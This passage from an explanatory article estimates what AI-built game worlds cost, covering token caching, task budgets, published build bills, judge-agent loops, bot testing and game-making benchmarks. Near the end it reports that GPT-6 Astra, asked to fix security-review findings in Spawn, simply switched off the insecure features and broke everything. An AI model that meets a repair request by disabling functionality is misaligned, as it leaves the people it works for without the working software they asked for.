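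Anthropic makes this affordable by discounting cached input, which is text the model has already processed in the same job. The server keeps the results of processing that text and loads them instead of repeating the work. For Opus 5, cached input costs $0.50 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal price. Storing the text costs more than normal input, at $6.25 per million tokens for five minutes or $10 for an hour. Each new use restarts the storage period.

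Lehrburger's guide includes a short program that calculates this kind of bill. The table below applies the same method to a hypothetical job of 50 rounds. In each round, the model reads 2,000 new tokens, about one screenshot's worth, and writes 4,000.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model writes | 200,000 | $25.00 | $5.00 |
| New text it reads, which the server stores | 296,000 | $6.25 | $1.85 |
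| Stored text it reads again | 7,154,000 | $0.50 | $3.58 |
| Total | | | $10.43 |

The second row includes most of the model's own writing, because each reply comes back as input in the next round. Without caching, the same job would cost about $42.

So a bill of about $10 is quite believable, but it needn't involve a million tokens. This job uses 300,000 tokens if you count each one once, and more than 7 million if you count it again every time it is reread. Other people's figures are ambiguous in the same way, such as the 25 million tokens Kobsik gives for a *Minecraft* clone.

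Karpathy's million tokens probably don't include all the text the model reread. If they did, the model could have done only about 20 rounds, each adding 5,000 tokens. At 4,000 written tokens per round, it would have written about 80,000, hardly more than the finished code, and the bill would have been about $3 rather than $10. Writing that much takes 25 minutes, which leaves most of the two hours unexplained.

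The number of rounds also affects the price. If the model did the hypothetical job in 100 rounds of half the size, it would write the same amount but reread more, raising the bill to about $14. So a model that checks its work after every small change costs more than one that checks less often, even if both produce the same code.

Ten dollars appears to be an ordinary price for an agent's work, judging by other jobs. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 cost an average of $8.23 per task on CursorBench, a set of programming tests from the makers of the coding tool Cursor. Anthropic says its coding tool, Claude Code, costs large companies an average of around $13 per programmer per working day.

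### A budget that the model can see

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature for giving a model a budget of this kind. Karpathy may instead have put a number in his prompt, and he would have had to if he was working in Claude Code, because the feature doesn't work there.

A task budget covers everything the model does in response to one request, including its thinking, its calls to tools such as a browser, the results that come back and the text it writes. It counts each piece only once, however often the software sends it again. In Anthropic's example, a model with a budget of 100,000 tokens checks some code for security problems:

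1. It writes 5,000 tokens of thinking and a command, which leaves 95,000.
2. The command returns 2,800 tokens of results, and the model writes another 4,000, which leaves 88,200.
3. A second command returns 1,200 tokens and the model writes a 6,000-token report, which leaves 81,000.

During the job the model receives a running countdown of its remaining tokens, which it can use to prioritize work and finish properly before they run out. For a scene like Karpathy's, that might mean leaving out a few trees to save enough tokens to repair Bilbo's door. The model also thinks less as the budget shrinks.

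The budget is only advisory. The model may go over it if stopping mid-action would do more harm than finishing. Programmers who need a firm limit can set a maximum length for each reply, but a long job may contain many replies. Companies can also set a dollar limit on a group of users' spending.

A million-token task budget doesn't limit the cost to $10, because it doesn't count rereading. If a model used the whole million over 100 equal rounds and wrote a quarter of it, as in the simplest estimate, the bill with caching would be about $37, two-thirds of it for rereading. The software can reduce this by replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary, but the model then loses some detail. Anyone who sells custom worlds at a fixed price will also need to set a limit in dollars or absorb the cost of jobs that run long.

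### What the figure leaves out

The $10 excludes Karpathy's own time as well as the ElevenLabs sound. At $50 an hour, the wage of the hypothetical programmer from earlier, half an hour spent writing the request, watching the result and putting the code online would cost $25, more than the model cost. A hobbyist may enjoy that half hour and not count it as a cost.

Failed attempts can easily double the bill. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Willison (2026) gave the model his usual test, which is to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The bicycle in the first drawing had no wheels, and the second attempt was better.

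Keeping the scene online costs very little, because the program is a modest amount of text and each viewer's own computer draws the pictures. Anthropic also charges 8 cents an hour to run an agent on its servers, though people can run agents on their own machines instead.

Later changes are also fairly cheap. If Karpathy came back a week later to fix the floating windows, the stored conversation would have expired, so the model would have to read the program again, which would cost 34 to 52 cents. Moving a window takes only a few lines of code, so the whole repair, including a little thinking and a screenshot or two, might well cost less than a dollar. This helps Karpathy's case, because people who order a personal world will probably want to change it.

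Many customers would not be billed for tokens. Anthropic included Opus 5 in a $20 monthly subscription at launch. The tokens count against usage limits, but subscribers who have some allowance left can request a scene at no extra charge.

### The price since August

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, less than eight weeks after Karpathy's post. It costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, 20% less than Opus 5. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports a larger cut for cached input, from $0.50 to $0.20. That matters a lot for agents because they reread so much.

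Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* estimates that typical work costs 40% less on the new model than on Opus 5, partly because the new model needs fewer tokens. The estimate is the company's own, but lower prices alone cut the cost of the invented 50-round job by 34%, from $10.43 to $6.91. If the 40% also holds for animated scenes, a $10 scene now costs about $6.

The next table shows what the same 50-round job would cost on other current Claude models, at the prices in a later version of Anthropic's *Pricing*. The figures assume that every model uses the same number of tokens, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

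| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Cached input, per million | 50-round job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (August) | $5 | $25 | $0.50 | $10.43 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | $6.91 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 | $12.39 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $3.46 |
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 to $0.50 | $0.50 to $2.50 | $0.01 to $0.05 | $0.83 |

Fable 5.2 is the newest and strongest of these models. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, pairing new, record-high benchmarks*, reports that it came out on 9 November and writes up to 30% faster than its predecessor. Customers can now use a considerably better model than Karpathy had for a little more than his budget. In August the same job on Fable 5 would have cost about $21.

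Sonnet 5.5 may be the better choice for making a cheap world. In September Willison found it almost as good as Opus 5.5 at some coding tasks, including the 3D animations that people like to share. Anthropic then halved the price of its cached input in October, which the company says makes most agent work about 20% cheaper (*Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, 2026). If Sonnet 5.5 can make a scene like Karpathy's in about as many tokens, the price of such a scene has fallen by roughly two-thirds in four months.

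Competition explains some of these cuts. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* describes Opus 5 as a response to price pressure from OpenAI and Chinese companies. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, reports that Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and describes a continuing price war. Companies in a price war may set prices too low to sustain, so some of these could go back up.

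Prices haven't fallen steadily either. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1, then $5 and $25 for every Opus model from 4.5 to 5. Opus 4.7 had the same prices per token as Opus 4.6 but split the same text into about 30% more tokens, so each page cost about 30% more.

The job would cost less than a dollar with Haiku 5.5, even though its prices rise fivefold for requests over 100,000 tokens. But Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for quick, repetitive work, and a whole animated scene is much harder. Lehrburger advises programmers to compare models by the cost of a finished task, since a more expensive model can cost less overall if it needs fewer rounds. By that measure, Haiku 5.5 could make eight attempts at the scene and still cost less than Opus 5.5, though someone would have to review all eight.

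## What larger and playable builds have cost

Karpathy's $10 scene can only be watched. Other people have published costs for playable builds, which range from about $5 to nearly $15,000. One small but complete game cost about $23, close enough to Karpathy's figure that a simple custom world already looks affordable. The showier games cost hundreds of dollars each.

The table lists these builds beside Karpathy's scene, starting with the cheapest. The two without a price come last.

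| Build | Model | Prompt | Tokens | Cost | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of INK TIDE | GPT-5.6 Sol | — | — | $5 | — | Rougher boat-racing game |
| Karpathy's scene | Opus 5 | A paragraph and a short instruction | 1 million (budget) | About $10 (budget) | 2 hours | Animation to watch |
| *Moonlight & Mayhem* | GPT-5.6 Sol | One prompt, then a short fix | 33 million | $23.28 | 52 minutes | Museum heist game |
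| Ryan Sael's lens lesson | Opus 5.5 | — | — | $25.66 | 86 minutes | Lesson about lenses |
| INK TIDE | Opus 5 | About 2,000 words | 690 million | $423 | One night | Boat-racing game |
| Cycling game | Opus 5 | — | 1.2 billion | $863 | — | Road race |
| *Gears of War* level | Fable 5.2 | Three lines | 8.63 billion | $14,710 | 43 hours 48 minutes | One level of a shooter |
| *Minecraft* clone | Opus 5 | One prompt | 25 million | — | — | Endless landscape with 15 biomes |
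| The Long Silence | Opus 5 | Several prompts | — | — | Over 24 hours | Space exploration game |

The token counts vary far more than the dollar figures, and most of this section is about why.

### A game for about $23

*Moonlight & Mayhem* (Willison, 2026) gives the most complete record of costs. Willison gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the raccoon-heist prompt he had tried on Claude Fable 5 two days earlier, using a mode that relies heavily on helper agents. In the resulting game, the player rescues two raccoons from a museum, and all three stand on each other's shoulders to steal a golden sardine. In the first version, a giant black eyeball floated over each raccoon. Willison asked why, then typed "Fix it", and the model fixed the problem.

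The model processed 700,700 new input tokens and 32.5 million cached ones, and generated 148,000 output tokens. Willison pays for a monthly subscription, so the $23.28 is an estimate of what those tokens would have cost at public prices. The estimate appears to leave out the cost of the textures, which came from a separate image generator.

The game used about 849,000 tokens, counting each once. That is close to Karpathy's million, so this is the fairest comparison available. At Opus 5's prices, the same tokens would cost about $24, and a full million in the same proportions would cost about $28. Karpathy's job must therefore have used far fewer tokens than its budget allowed, involved less rereading than this one, or cost more than $10.

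It also suggests that making something playable needn't add much to the price. The simplest estimate for Karpathy's scene assumed that the model wrote 250,000 tokens, more than this whole game needed. A game needs extra code for controls and rules, but the model doesn't have to script the player's movements, as it would in an animation.

The $5 copy of INK TIDE supports the same conclusion, though a copyist starts with a finished design. INK TIDE cost about 85 times as much. Some of the extra money went to better graphics, and some probably went to decisions that the copyist didn't have to make. Writing its 2,000-word prompt would add $100, assuming two hours of work at the $50 an hour used earlier.

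### Shumer's loop

Many of the summer's games used a method from Matt Shumer, an AI investor and entrepreneur, as Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) reports. He calls it the Gauntlet Loop. He first used it to make a browser shooter in the style of *Call of Duty*, then put the prompt online. It is only three paragraphs long, according to 新智元, and says almost nothing about how to build a game. The process goes like this:

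1. The user names a commercial game as the standard. Shumer asked for a shooter with the quality of *Call of Duty* in everything from textures to physics.
2. The main agent splits the job into small parts, such as weapons or lighting, and gives each part to an agent of its own.
3. Each agent builds its part, runs it and takes screenshots.
4. A separate judging agent compares the screenshots with the commercial game, side by side and without knowing which is which.
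5. If the new game looks worse, the judge names the biggest difference and sends the part back. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat.

The separate judge and the very high standard are meant to keep the model from stopping too early. But Opus 5 can't really match a game that took hundreds of people years to make, so the judge could go on rejecting its work forever. *Opus 5游戏提示词爆火！24小时复刻3A巨作* (鹭羽, 2026) points out that the user has to end the process. The cost of such a game therefore depends a great deal on how long its maker lets the model keep working.

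The Long Silence, a space game by a user named Anshu, shows the loop in practice. Anshu first asked Opus 5 for a game in which the player could walk around and fly a ship, at 60 frames a second in a browser if possible, and left the story and technical design to the model. Once that version was playable, Anshu set a 24-hour goal of improving how it looked. A judging agent compared screenshots with big-budget space games such as *Starfield* and was instructed not to lower the standard. Opus 5 also wrote 17 compulsory checks for itself, with scripts that captured scenes and measured frame rates.

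Anshu followed the model's progress by phone and told it to change priorities when it spent too long on the planets. Afterwards Anshu used other Claude sessions to repair rendering faults, tidy the code and put the game online. 鹭羽 gives no price. The lens lesson cost about $18 an hour and the raccoon game about $27, so 24 hours at those rates would cost between $430 and $645. Many agents working in parallel would cost much more.

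### Why the loop uses so many tokens

If an agent adds $k$ tokens to its conversation in each round and rereads all the earlier ones, then over $n$ rounds it rereads

$$R = k\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

If each round adds 6,000 tokens, the model rereads about 7 million tokens over 50 rounds and about 30 million over 100, so doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the rereading.

Splitting 100 rounds evenly between two agents halves the number of tokens reread, to about 15 million in total. But the loop also creates far more work, because every rejection starts another series of edits and screenshots, and the judge uses tokens as well.

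Generative AI Art, a newsletter, reports that Ryan Campbell's kart racer took 127 agents and 11 rounds of revision. If each agent did a job the size of the previous section's hypothetical 50-round job, which cost $10.43, together they would use about 970 million tokens and cost about $1,325. Campbell's agents may have had smaller jobs, but with that many agents, a short prompt could plausibly lead to a billion tokens.

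### Sixty cents or ten dollars per million

INK TIDE cost $423 for 690 million tokens, or about $0.61 per million. The cycling game cost about $0.72 per million. Karpathy quoted $10 per million for the same model in the same summer, 14 to 16 times as much.

Cached input can explain a gap of this size, because Opus 5 charges $0.50 per million tokens for it and $5 for new input. Let $c$ be the share of INK TIDE's tokens that came from the cache. Even if the model had written nothing at all, which would be the cheapest case, the average price requires

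$$0.50c + 5(1-c) \le 0.613 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c \ge 0.975$$

So at list prices, at least 97.5% of INK TIDE's tokens must have been cached input. For the cycling game, the minimum is about 95%. These shares are in line with Willison's raccoon game, the only one with a full breakdown, where cached input made up 97.5% of the tokens.

Estimating how many tokens the model wrote gives a second check. The estimate assumes that the model read one new token from outside for every two it wrote, and that the server stored all of them for five minutes. INK TIDE's bill then corresponds to about 2.4 million tokens written, with roughly 290 reread for each, and the cycling game's to about 8 million written, with about 150 reread for each.

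Measured figures fall in much the same range. Building the raccoon game took 220 reread tokens for each one written. Konrad's *Cost Rollup* itemises a software project, not a game, in which a main agent and 58 workers wrote 10.6 million tokens and reread 1.06 billion, or about 100 for each one written. The ratios are this high because agents take small steps in long conversations. An agent that writes 500 tokens at a time in a 110,000-token conversation rereads 220 tokens for each one it writes.

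Rereading therefore accounts for the whole gap in cost per token, and there is no sign that Karpathy paid more than anyone else for the same work. INK TIDE's total includes the same text hundreds of times, while Karpathy's budget most likely includes it once. In the hypothetical 50-round job, the same $10.43 bill works out to $1.36 per million tokens if every rereading is counted, and about $35 if the text is counted only once.

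The estimated cost of Pankaj Kumar's *Minecraft* clone depends on how he counted the 25 million tokens that Kobsik reports. If the total includes text the model reread, the game probably cost between $15 and $35. If it counts each token only once, the game cost at least $125, because new text costs at least $5 per million tokens.

Total tokens can be compared across projects only if their makers counted them the same way. Tokens written are easier to compare because a model writes each one only once, but the comparison is still rough because companies split text into tokens differently. Dollars at public prices are the best measure for someone who wants to buy a world, as long as the model and date are clear.

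The cost of the same build can change within a few months. By the estimate above, rereading accounted for about $340 of INK TIDE's $423. At Opus 5.5's lower prices, the same tokens would cost about $200, and the cycling game's tokens would cost about $450.

### The $14,710 level

People still run up larger bills even though tokens are cheaper. In November 2026 the YouTuber Matthew Berman showed a level that Claude Fable 5.2 had built in Unreal Engine 5, software that professional studios use. The level was modelled on the shooter *Gears of War: E-Day*. TecStudio's *Claude Fable 5.2 cria shooter inspirado em Gears of War* (2026) describes enemies that react to the player, allies who help him up when he falls, and some clumsy animation when he climbs over obstacles. Berman wrote three lines and then left the model to work for almost 44 hours.

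The $14,710 is an estimate at public prices that reached TecStudio through two other outlets, and nobody has confirmed what Berman paid. It comes to $1.70 per million tokens, well above the rate for INK TIDE, although cached input on Fable 5.2 costs only $0.20 per million. Under the same assumptions as before, the model would have written about 240 million tokens, a hundred times as many as for INK TIDE. That would take about 30 agents writing nonstop at Opus 5's speed, which is possible, but the estimate may instead be based on older, higher cache prices.

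Either way, that single level cost as much as 1,400 scenes on Karpathy's $10 budget. A few dollars is not yet enough to get a world that looks like a new commercial release.

The same model has made a much larger game in less time. In *Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game*, Toumbourou (2026) describes leaving it to work overnight and waking up to a fighting game with twelve stages. The model had access to his OpenAI and ElevenLabs accounts and generated about 175 images and 140 audio clips. He doesn't give a price, but the full cost would include charges from both companies and from the model's provider.

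Some very low figures are estimates, not bills. *Operation Blackout* (2026), a browser shooter from the GitHub user binRick, has about 38,800 lines of code. Its page lists an estimated cost of $27.02 to regenerate them and $2.46 million for human programmers to write them, about 91,000 times as much. Both figures come from formulas applied to the finished code. Another tool on the same page estimates the human cost at $1.26 million.

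At 10 to 15 tokens a line, writing that much code once with Opus 5 would cost $10 to $15. That leaves little of the $27 for the planning, rereading and repairs that made up most of the cost of other builds. The game is also unfinished. *Operation Blackout* states that agents stopped partway through eight gameplay systems, and that the weapons, enemies and audio have had little testing in play.

### The runs nobody reports

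People usually post the games that worked. A buyer needs to know the total cost of getting a good game, including discarded attempts, but almost nobody publishes it.

The two raccoon games are a useful exception. In *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5*, Willison (2026) was impressed by the first as a starting point but decided that "it's not a good game". Its other two raccoons are only decoration. If he had posted only the second game, readers would have seen a single prompt succeed for $23.28. Anyone who took the same route would have paid for both attempts, and he gives no price for the first.

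It would help if makers reported even just the number of attempts. Kobsik mentions that Alex Ermolov got his snowboarding demo without visible faults on the first attempt, which is more than most makers reveal. Toumbourou writes that the model made his game in one shot, but the model started with his nephew's drawings and the code of a June version that wasn't worth playing for more than a couple of minutes. He wrote about the June version only after he had a success to compare it with.

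Companies can be just as selective about what they report. OpenAI's *Building games with Astra* (2026) describes a space game with 2,048 star systems, made with a newer OpenAI model over many rounds of human feedback. It reports that one change cut wasted terrain calculations in a test from 6,074 to 13, but not how many tokens, dollars or hours the game took.

Selective reporting can also make games look more expensive than they are, because someone who made a decent small game for $8 has less reason to publish the cost than someone who got a bill for $14,710. The table may therefore overstate what people typically spend, even though it understates what they would have to spend to be sure of a good result.

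Many of the best-known builds are copies, too. Axios says current models can really only remake existing games, and that anything that looks original can take a lot of expensive prompting. The first claim is too strong, since the museum heist isn't a remake of any obvious game. The second is a real problem for custom worlds. Shumer's judge needs something to compare the work with, such as the many pictures of *Call of Duty*, and there are no pictures of the Hobbiton a reader imagined as a child.

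One way around this is to make the pictures first, as OpenAI's developer did for the space game. He generated concept art, rejected one set as too realistic and the next as too simple, and used the images he liked as targets for the model. The pictures probably cost little to generate, but the reader would need to spend time correcting them.

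## Whether a model can test its game and make it fun

A bigger token budget doesn't help much with faults that the model can't see. Karpathy admitted that Opus 5 had to judge movement from screenshots and that his scene still had some rough spots. A rough spot that would only look bad in an animation can stop the player from getting any further in a game.

Newer models partly work around the limit by writing programs that play their games. These programs are good at finding crashes and dead ends, but they can't show whether a person would be bored.

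### What a screenshot leaves out

One commenter on Karpathy's post had found that most models failed to make a playable pinball game. They included all the right parts but arranged them badly. A wall blocked the launch chute, the flippers turned the wrong way, or the ball fell through a hole before the flippers could reach it. Opus 5 was the first model the commenter had seen make a playable game from one prompt.

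A model might spot a blocked chute in a still picture, but many collision faults don't show up in one. Suppose a small ball moves at 40 units a second in a game that updates 60 times a second. It moves 0.67 units per update, so it can be in front of a flipper 0.3 units thick at one update and behind it at the next without touching it, and neither picture shows anything wrong. A still picture also can't show whether a car turned as soon as the player pressed the key or half a second later, or how easily a player could slip past three guards.

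*GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists other faults that show up only when someone plays the game, such as enemies that do nothing and goals that players can't reach.

Models miss visible faults too. Willison reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed screenshots while it built *Moonlight & Mayhem* but missed the giant black eyeballs over the raccoons. The judging agent in Shumer's loop also works from screenshots, so it could approve a game that looks good but has broken controls.

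### Testing with numbers

A model can learn a lot about a game without watching it, because the program stores every position and score as a number. Willison describes how Claude Fable 5 tested its own version of the raccoon game this way. After adding a guard dog, it wrote a script that put the raccoon six units from the dog, waited two seconds and printed both animals' positions. The script waited three more seconds, printed the dog's position again and took a screenshot. From tests like this, the model could confirm that the dog wandered, picked up the scent and caught the raccoon.

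Testing also exposed a bug that could easily have been missed in a screenshot. The star rating on the victory screen was accidentally as large as the whole screen. It lay over the "next night" button and blocked every tap, so a player who won the first night couldn't start the second.

Fable 5 fixed that fault, and its game worked. Willison still found it boring and much too easy. Each night lasted a fixed time, and a player who had collected everything could only wait for dawn. The model's tests covered the guards, the dog, winning and losing, but they couldn't detect that the player was left with nothing to do.

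### Does it run, and does it follow its rules?

A game has to run, be possible to finish, and make people want to keep playing. Software can check fairly well whether a game runs and partly whether it can be finished, but finding out whether people want to keep playing requires people to play it.

Cai, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *Spec2Game* that whether a game runs is a poor measure of its quality. They gave 14 models detailed descriptions of small two-dimensional games, from *Snake* to a miniature adventure in the style of *Zelda*, and changed some rules so that the models couldn't just reproduce the usual version. Six automatic checks tested, among other things, whether the program opened a window, ran for about five seconds and closed properly.

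In the part of the study that included every model, 387 of 630 games passed all six checks, but 87 of those scored below 60 out of 100 for following the description. On average, the models scored 81 for creating the right objects, 46 for the rules and 44 for the goals and endings. GPT-5.6 Sol's games almost always ran, scoring 99 on that measure, but they scored only 58 for following the description.

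Those results probably understate what an agent can do, because the models had to write each game without running it. They are still discouraging for anyone who wants a world with unusual rules, because the models found the rules harder to get right than the objects that make a good screenshot.

Luo and colleagues let agents run and revise the games they made in Godot, a free game engine. Each agent also had to submit recordings of key presses and mouse movements that demonstrated its game. The researchers replayed these recordings, and another model scored the resulting pictures against a list of requirements that the agent hadn't seen. The best agent scored 41.46% across 140 tasks.

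That study dates from June 2026, before Opus 5 came out. Art and the amount of content made up 70% of each score, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the game was unplayable. The judging model also received only two pictures per second of play. If an enemy raises its sword for 0.3 seconds before it strikes, a model that gets a picture every half second will miss the warning 40% of the time.

Finding a fault is a separate skill from fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol could remove the eyeballs but hadn't detected them. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026) can measure this gap because it has agents repair broken games in two conditions, one with the faults reported to them and one with some of the faults left for them to find.

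### What a bot can finish

A bot, meaning here a program that plays a game on its own, can look for crashes and dead ends. Stanford's *Automating Design Feedback for Interactive 3D Worlds* (2026), a lecture from a course on visual computing, describes an experiment with the board game *Catan*:

1. An agent read the rule book and wrote both the game and a set of tests for it.
2. Simple bots played the game to provoke crashes and illegal moves.
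3. The agent received the position and move that had caused each failure, and corrected the code.
4. A person watched the bots play, saved their good moves as examples and supplied better moves where they had played badly.
5. The improved bots reached new positions, which exposed more faults.

Even a bot that plays badly is useful here, because a crash is a fault in the game no matter who causes it. The person had to teach the bots to play well enough to reach situations that random moves would rarely produce.

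Some test scripts jump to one part of a game without playing through what comes before it. Fable 5's script moved the raccoon straight to the dog, which was a sensible way to test a chase but couldn't show that a player would ever meet the dog. To show that a player can finish a game, a bot has to start at the beginning and use only the player's controls.

Even then, a person may find the game impossible. In another example from the Stanford lecture, a bot learned to cross a narrow path with almost no room for error. When the researchers randomly changed some of its moves, it almost never got across. A bot trained with these random changes took a safer route.

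The arithmetic is harsh. If a player has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, the chance of crossing a ledge 300 steps long is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

A bot that never makes a mistake will clear every jump and report no problem. A model could gauge the difficulty better by making its bot clumsier or slower to react. But the bot would need to be about as clumsy as the customer, and the model would also have to account for the customer's taste, since some people enjoy failing a jump 20 times while others give up after three.

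### Willison changes his mind

In August Willison thought that designing fun games "remains a uniquely human trait". By late October he had changed his mind. He wrote that models had long been able to make things that look like games, but Opus 5.5 was now making games he enjoyed. He saw improvements in its 3D modelling, its music and, most importantly, its game design.

The four games that convinced him took very different amounts of work. *Tree Appreciator*, in which the player looks for differences between two computer-generated trees, came from a single prompt that told the model to think hard about making it "both fun and beautiful". Willison noted that the model worked on it for 3 hours and 7 minutes. *Emberwick*, a fantasy village to explore with companions, began with two prompts. He then asked for hills, cellars joined by a tunnel, and a mountain cave with a sleeping troll. He also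 made *Pumpkin Farmer*.

In *Battle Drones*, Willison (2026) describes the fourth game, a strategy game in the style of *Command & Conquer* that went through 12 major versions. He made the first in July with Fable 5, and it wasn't fun. The second had better artwork and let him watch the computer play against itself. For the third, in October, he switched to Opus 5.5 and asked it to "massively improve" the graphics and gameplay. It added five good-looking maps, but he still got bored quickly. He then told Opus 5.5 to "Make it a LOT more fun", and the fourth version was a lot more fun.

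The improvement seems to have needed both a better model and a direct request for fun, and perhaps also the three earlier versions, which Willison had played and found dull. Opus 5.5 made both the boring third version and the enjoyable fourth one, so the newer model can't fully explain the change. The request can't either, because Willison's August prompt had told Fable 5 to make sure the raccoon game was fun.

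He gave the agents a lot of direction on *Battle Drones*. They made 321 sets of changes to the program, and he played it repeatedly along the way. One version let two phones play each other by exchanging sounds through their microphones. A bot could have confirmed that the phones were communicating, but it would not have discovered that the sounds gave people headaches. He added online play because of the headaches.

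Willison's change of mind is somewhat more convincing because he had defended the opposite view in a talk a few weeks earlier. Several people he met at a technology gathering were also having similar experiences. He was less sure about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which he thought could build a game but was worse than Opus 5.5 at judging what would be fun. He expected OpenAI to catch up by the end of the year.

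### A birthday present

Around January 2026, Toumbourou's younger nephew asked him for a beat 'em up, a game in which the players walk along a street fighting groups of enemies. The boy had already drawn five heroes based on the family, including the dog, and 12 villains, and he wanted the family to rescue their puppy. Toumbourou gave him a first version in June, made mostly with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The boy was polite about it, but he told his uncle what was missing and kept asking about the game.

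In November, Toumbourou got early access to Claude Fable 5.2 and was encouraged to try it on his most ambitious project. The night before the children's next visit, he told it to finish the game, make it as fun as possible and let four people play with controllers. He gave it the drawings and named *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles* as the example to follow.

The model discarded most of the old code overnight. It got pictures and sounds from OpenAI's and ElevenLabs' services, and added story scenes, crates to smash and an ending that nobody had asked for. It also wrote a bot, ran it through all twelve stages in a browser with no visible window, and checked the screenshots for problems. By morning, it had good evidence that the game ran and had no dead ends.

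The family's requests the next day were of a different kind:

- The older nephew wanted his character to have a smash attack like the Hulk's. His brother had given him water powers, so they agreed that he would turn into the Hulk when he picked up his first power-up.
- The younger nephew wanted his own special weapon to be the strongest, since the game was named after him. Claude made it a blast of lightning and blue fire as wide as the screen.
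- Everyone liked unlocking family members by beating bosses, so they added uncles, aunts, grandparents and a great-grandmother. When the boy couldn't choose a special move for a relative, the family rang that person up and asked.

No bot would have suggested these additions. A game designer might have objected to making one player's weapon the strongest, because it spoils the balance, but this boy called it perfect. The additions also meet Nolan's demand for things that someone made for a reason.

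This is the best evidence so far for Karpathy's idea of a world made for particular people. The boy said the game was exactly as he had imagined it, and the family played through the afternoon and into the evening. The circumstances were very favorable, though, because the players were the characters, a relative who could program did the work unpaid, and the boy had been thinking about the design for most of a year. Toumbourou published his account the day after the model's release, so it can't show whether anyone was still playing a month later.

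### What strangers prefer

Strangers are harder to please. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), a large study, asked them to choose between games. It tested four models, each working with its own company's agent software, on 108 games. The agents started with an empty folder, some reference pictures and a specification of 2,500 to 5,100 words. A typical build took about three to eight hours.

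The researchers evaluated each game in three ways. Code tests checked the rules, such as whether an attack's warning movement lasted as long as it should. Another agent then played the game in a browser, and a judging model scored recordings of important moments. Finally, people played two games built from the same specification, without knowing which model had made which, and voted for the better one.

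The study turns the votes into a strength $\beta$ for each model, chosen so that the chance of model $a$ beating model $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_a - \beta_b)}}$$

A model's preference score is its average chance of beating the other three, as a percentage.

| Model | Code tests | 3D presentation | Playability | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
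| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 |

GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model Kimi K3 did about equally well in the code tests, but people liked Astra's games far more. Scores from the agent that played the games reflected some of this difference, mainly in how the games looked. But they put Kimi K3 clearly ahead of GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, whose games people preferred. Bai and colleagues point out that the judging model was given short, silent clips, whereas people played whole sessions.

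In the recordings, menus and instructions scored better than controls in 86% of the games. In about half of GLM-5.3's games, a player couldn't tell whether the program had registered a key press. Models have been trained on many website menus. Good controls need the camera, the movement and the response to a hit to work together within a fraction of a second, and screenshots help least with checking this.

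Bai and colleagues conclude that testing the running game is what makes players like it, but this is less certain than it sounds. They note that Kimi K3 spent 63.5% of its debugging on checks that never draw a picture, while the two OpenAI models spent about 90% of theirs on full builds, combined tests and live checks in a browser. However, most of that 90% consists of builds and their tests. The study's averages imply about 14 or 15 live browser checks per game for the OpenAI models and 25 to 28 for the two models that people liked less. The study also compared only four models, each using different software, so the OpenAI models may simply be better at making games.

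The preference scores are also relative. A vote that both games were bad counted as half a win for each, so if every vote had gone that way, all four models would have scored 50. The study included no Claude model, so its results can't be used to test Willison's opinion that Opus 5.5 has a better sense of fun than Astra. And a person who prefers one game to another may have played neither for more than a few minutes.

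### The buyer as first tester

A world made for one person usually has no earlier players, so the buyer finds the faults.

In *Escape from Earth*, Salge (2026) describes giving Opus 5.5 a three-page idea from 2005 about an alien who crashes on prehistoric Earth and has to teach humans enough technology to repair the ship. After 17 minutes he had a complete, playable game. He watched a friend play it, and they agreed that it was too easy and had too little conflict. A second version took 10 minutes and felt too simple. For the third, he worked out a longer design with the model, which then built the game in 30 minutes. He was impressed, although he found the result a little bloated and not always intuitive.

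The model spent about an hour building, and Salge spent a few hours on the design. At the $50 an hour used earlier, three hours of design would cost $150, many times the price of Karpathy's scene.

One way to reduce this work is to build private worlds on a shared system, so that one player's bug report helps the rest. Willison tried Spawn, an online game in which players ask an agent called Savi to change the world around them. He asked for a castle and a dragon, then flew the dragon around the castle. When a player finds a bug, Savi reports it, and other agents usually fix it within an hour. Spawn's developer says this costs more than $3 million a month in tokens.

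A model's repairs can also go wrong. When Spawn's team asked GPT-6 Astra to fix the problems found in a security review, it switched off the insecure features, and everything stopped working.

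## Worlds written as code and worlds generated frame by frame

Karpathy's scene took two hours to make, so it was on demand only in a loose sense. World models, which generate each video frame as the player moves, can start within moments. The best known, Google DeepMind's Genie, makes worlds that look far more realistic than Karpathy's Hobbiton. But a session in the newest version lasts at most two minutes and costs about $6 a minute.

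### What the computer does in each case

A finished program keeps a list of numbers that describe its world, such as where Bilbo stands and whether his door is open. Programmers call this list the state. While someone plays, an ordinary computer repeats a short loop, often 60 times a second:

1. It reads the keyboard and mouse.
2. It applies the rules in the code to update the state, for example by changing the door from closed to open.
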